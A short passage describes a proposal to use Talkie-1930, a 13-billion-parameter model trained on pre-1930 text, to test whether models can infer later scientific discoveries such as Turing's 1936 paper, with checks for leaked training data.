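Modern models can be tested only on the few years of papers published since their training cutoffs. Talkie-1930 could extend the test to decades. Levine and colleagues suggest using Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers to test whether such a model can arrive at later discoveries, and the paper's header could also be used in this test. A paper from 1955 is 25 years beyond Talkie's cutoff, about as far as 2050 is from the cutoffs of current models, and its real text is available for comparison. Researchers would first have to check that no text about the paper had leaked into the training data. Talkie, with 13 billion parameters,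 may also be too weak to infer much from a header, so the test would be more informative on the larger model that Levine and colleagues plan to train.
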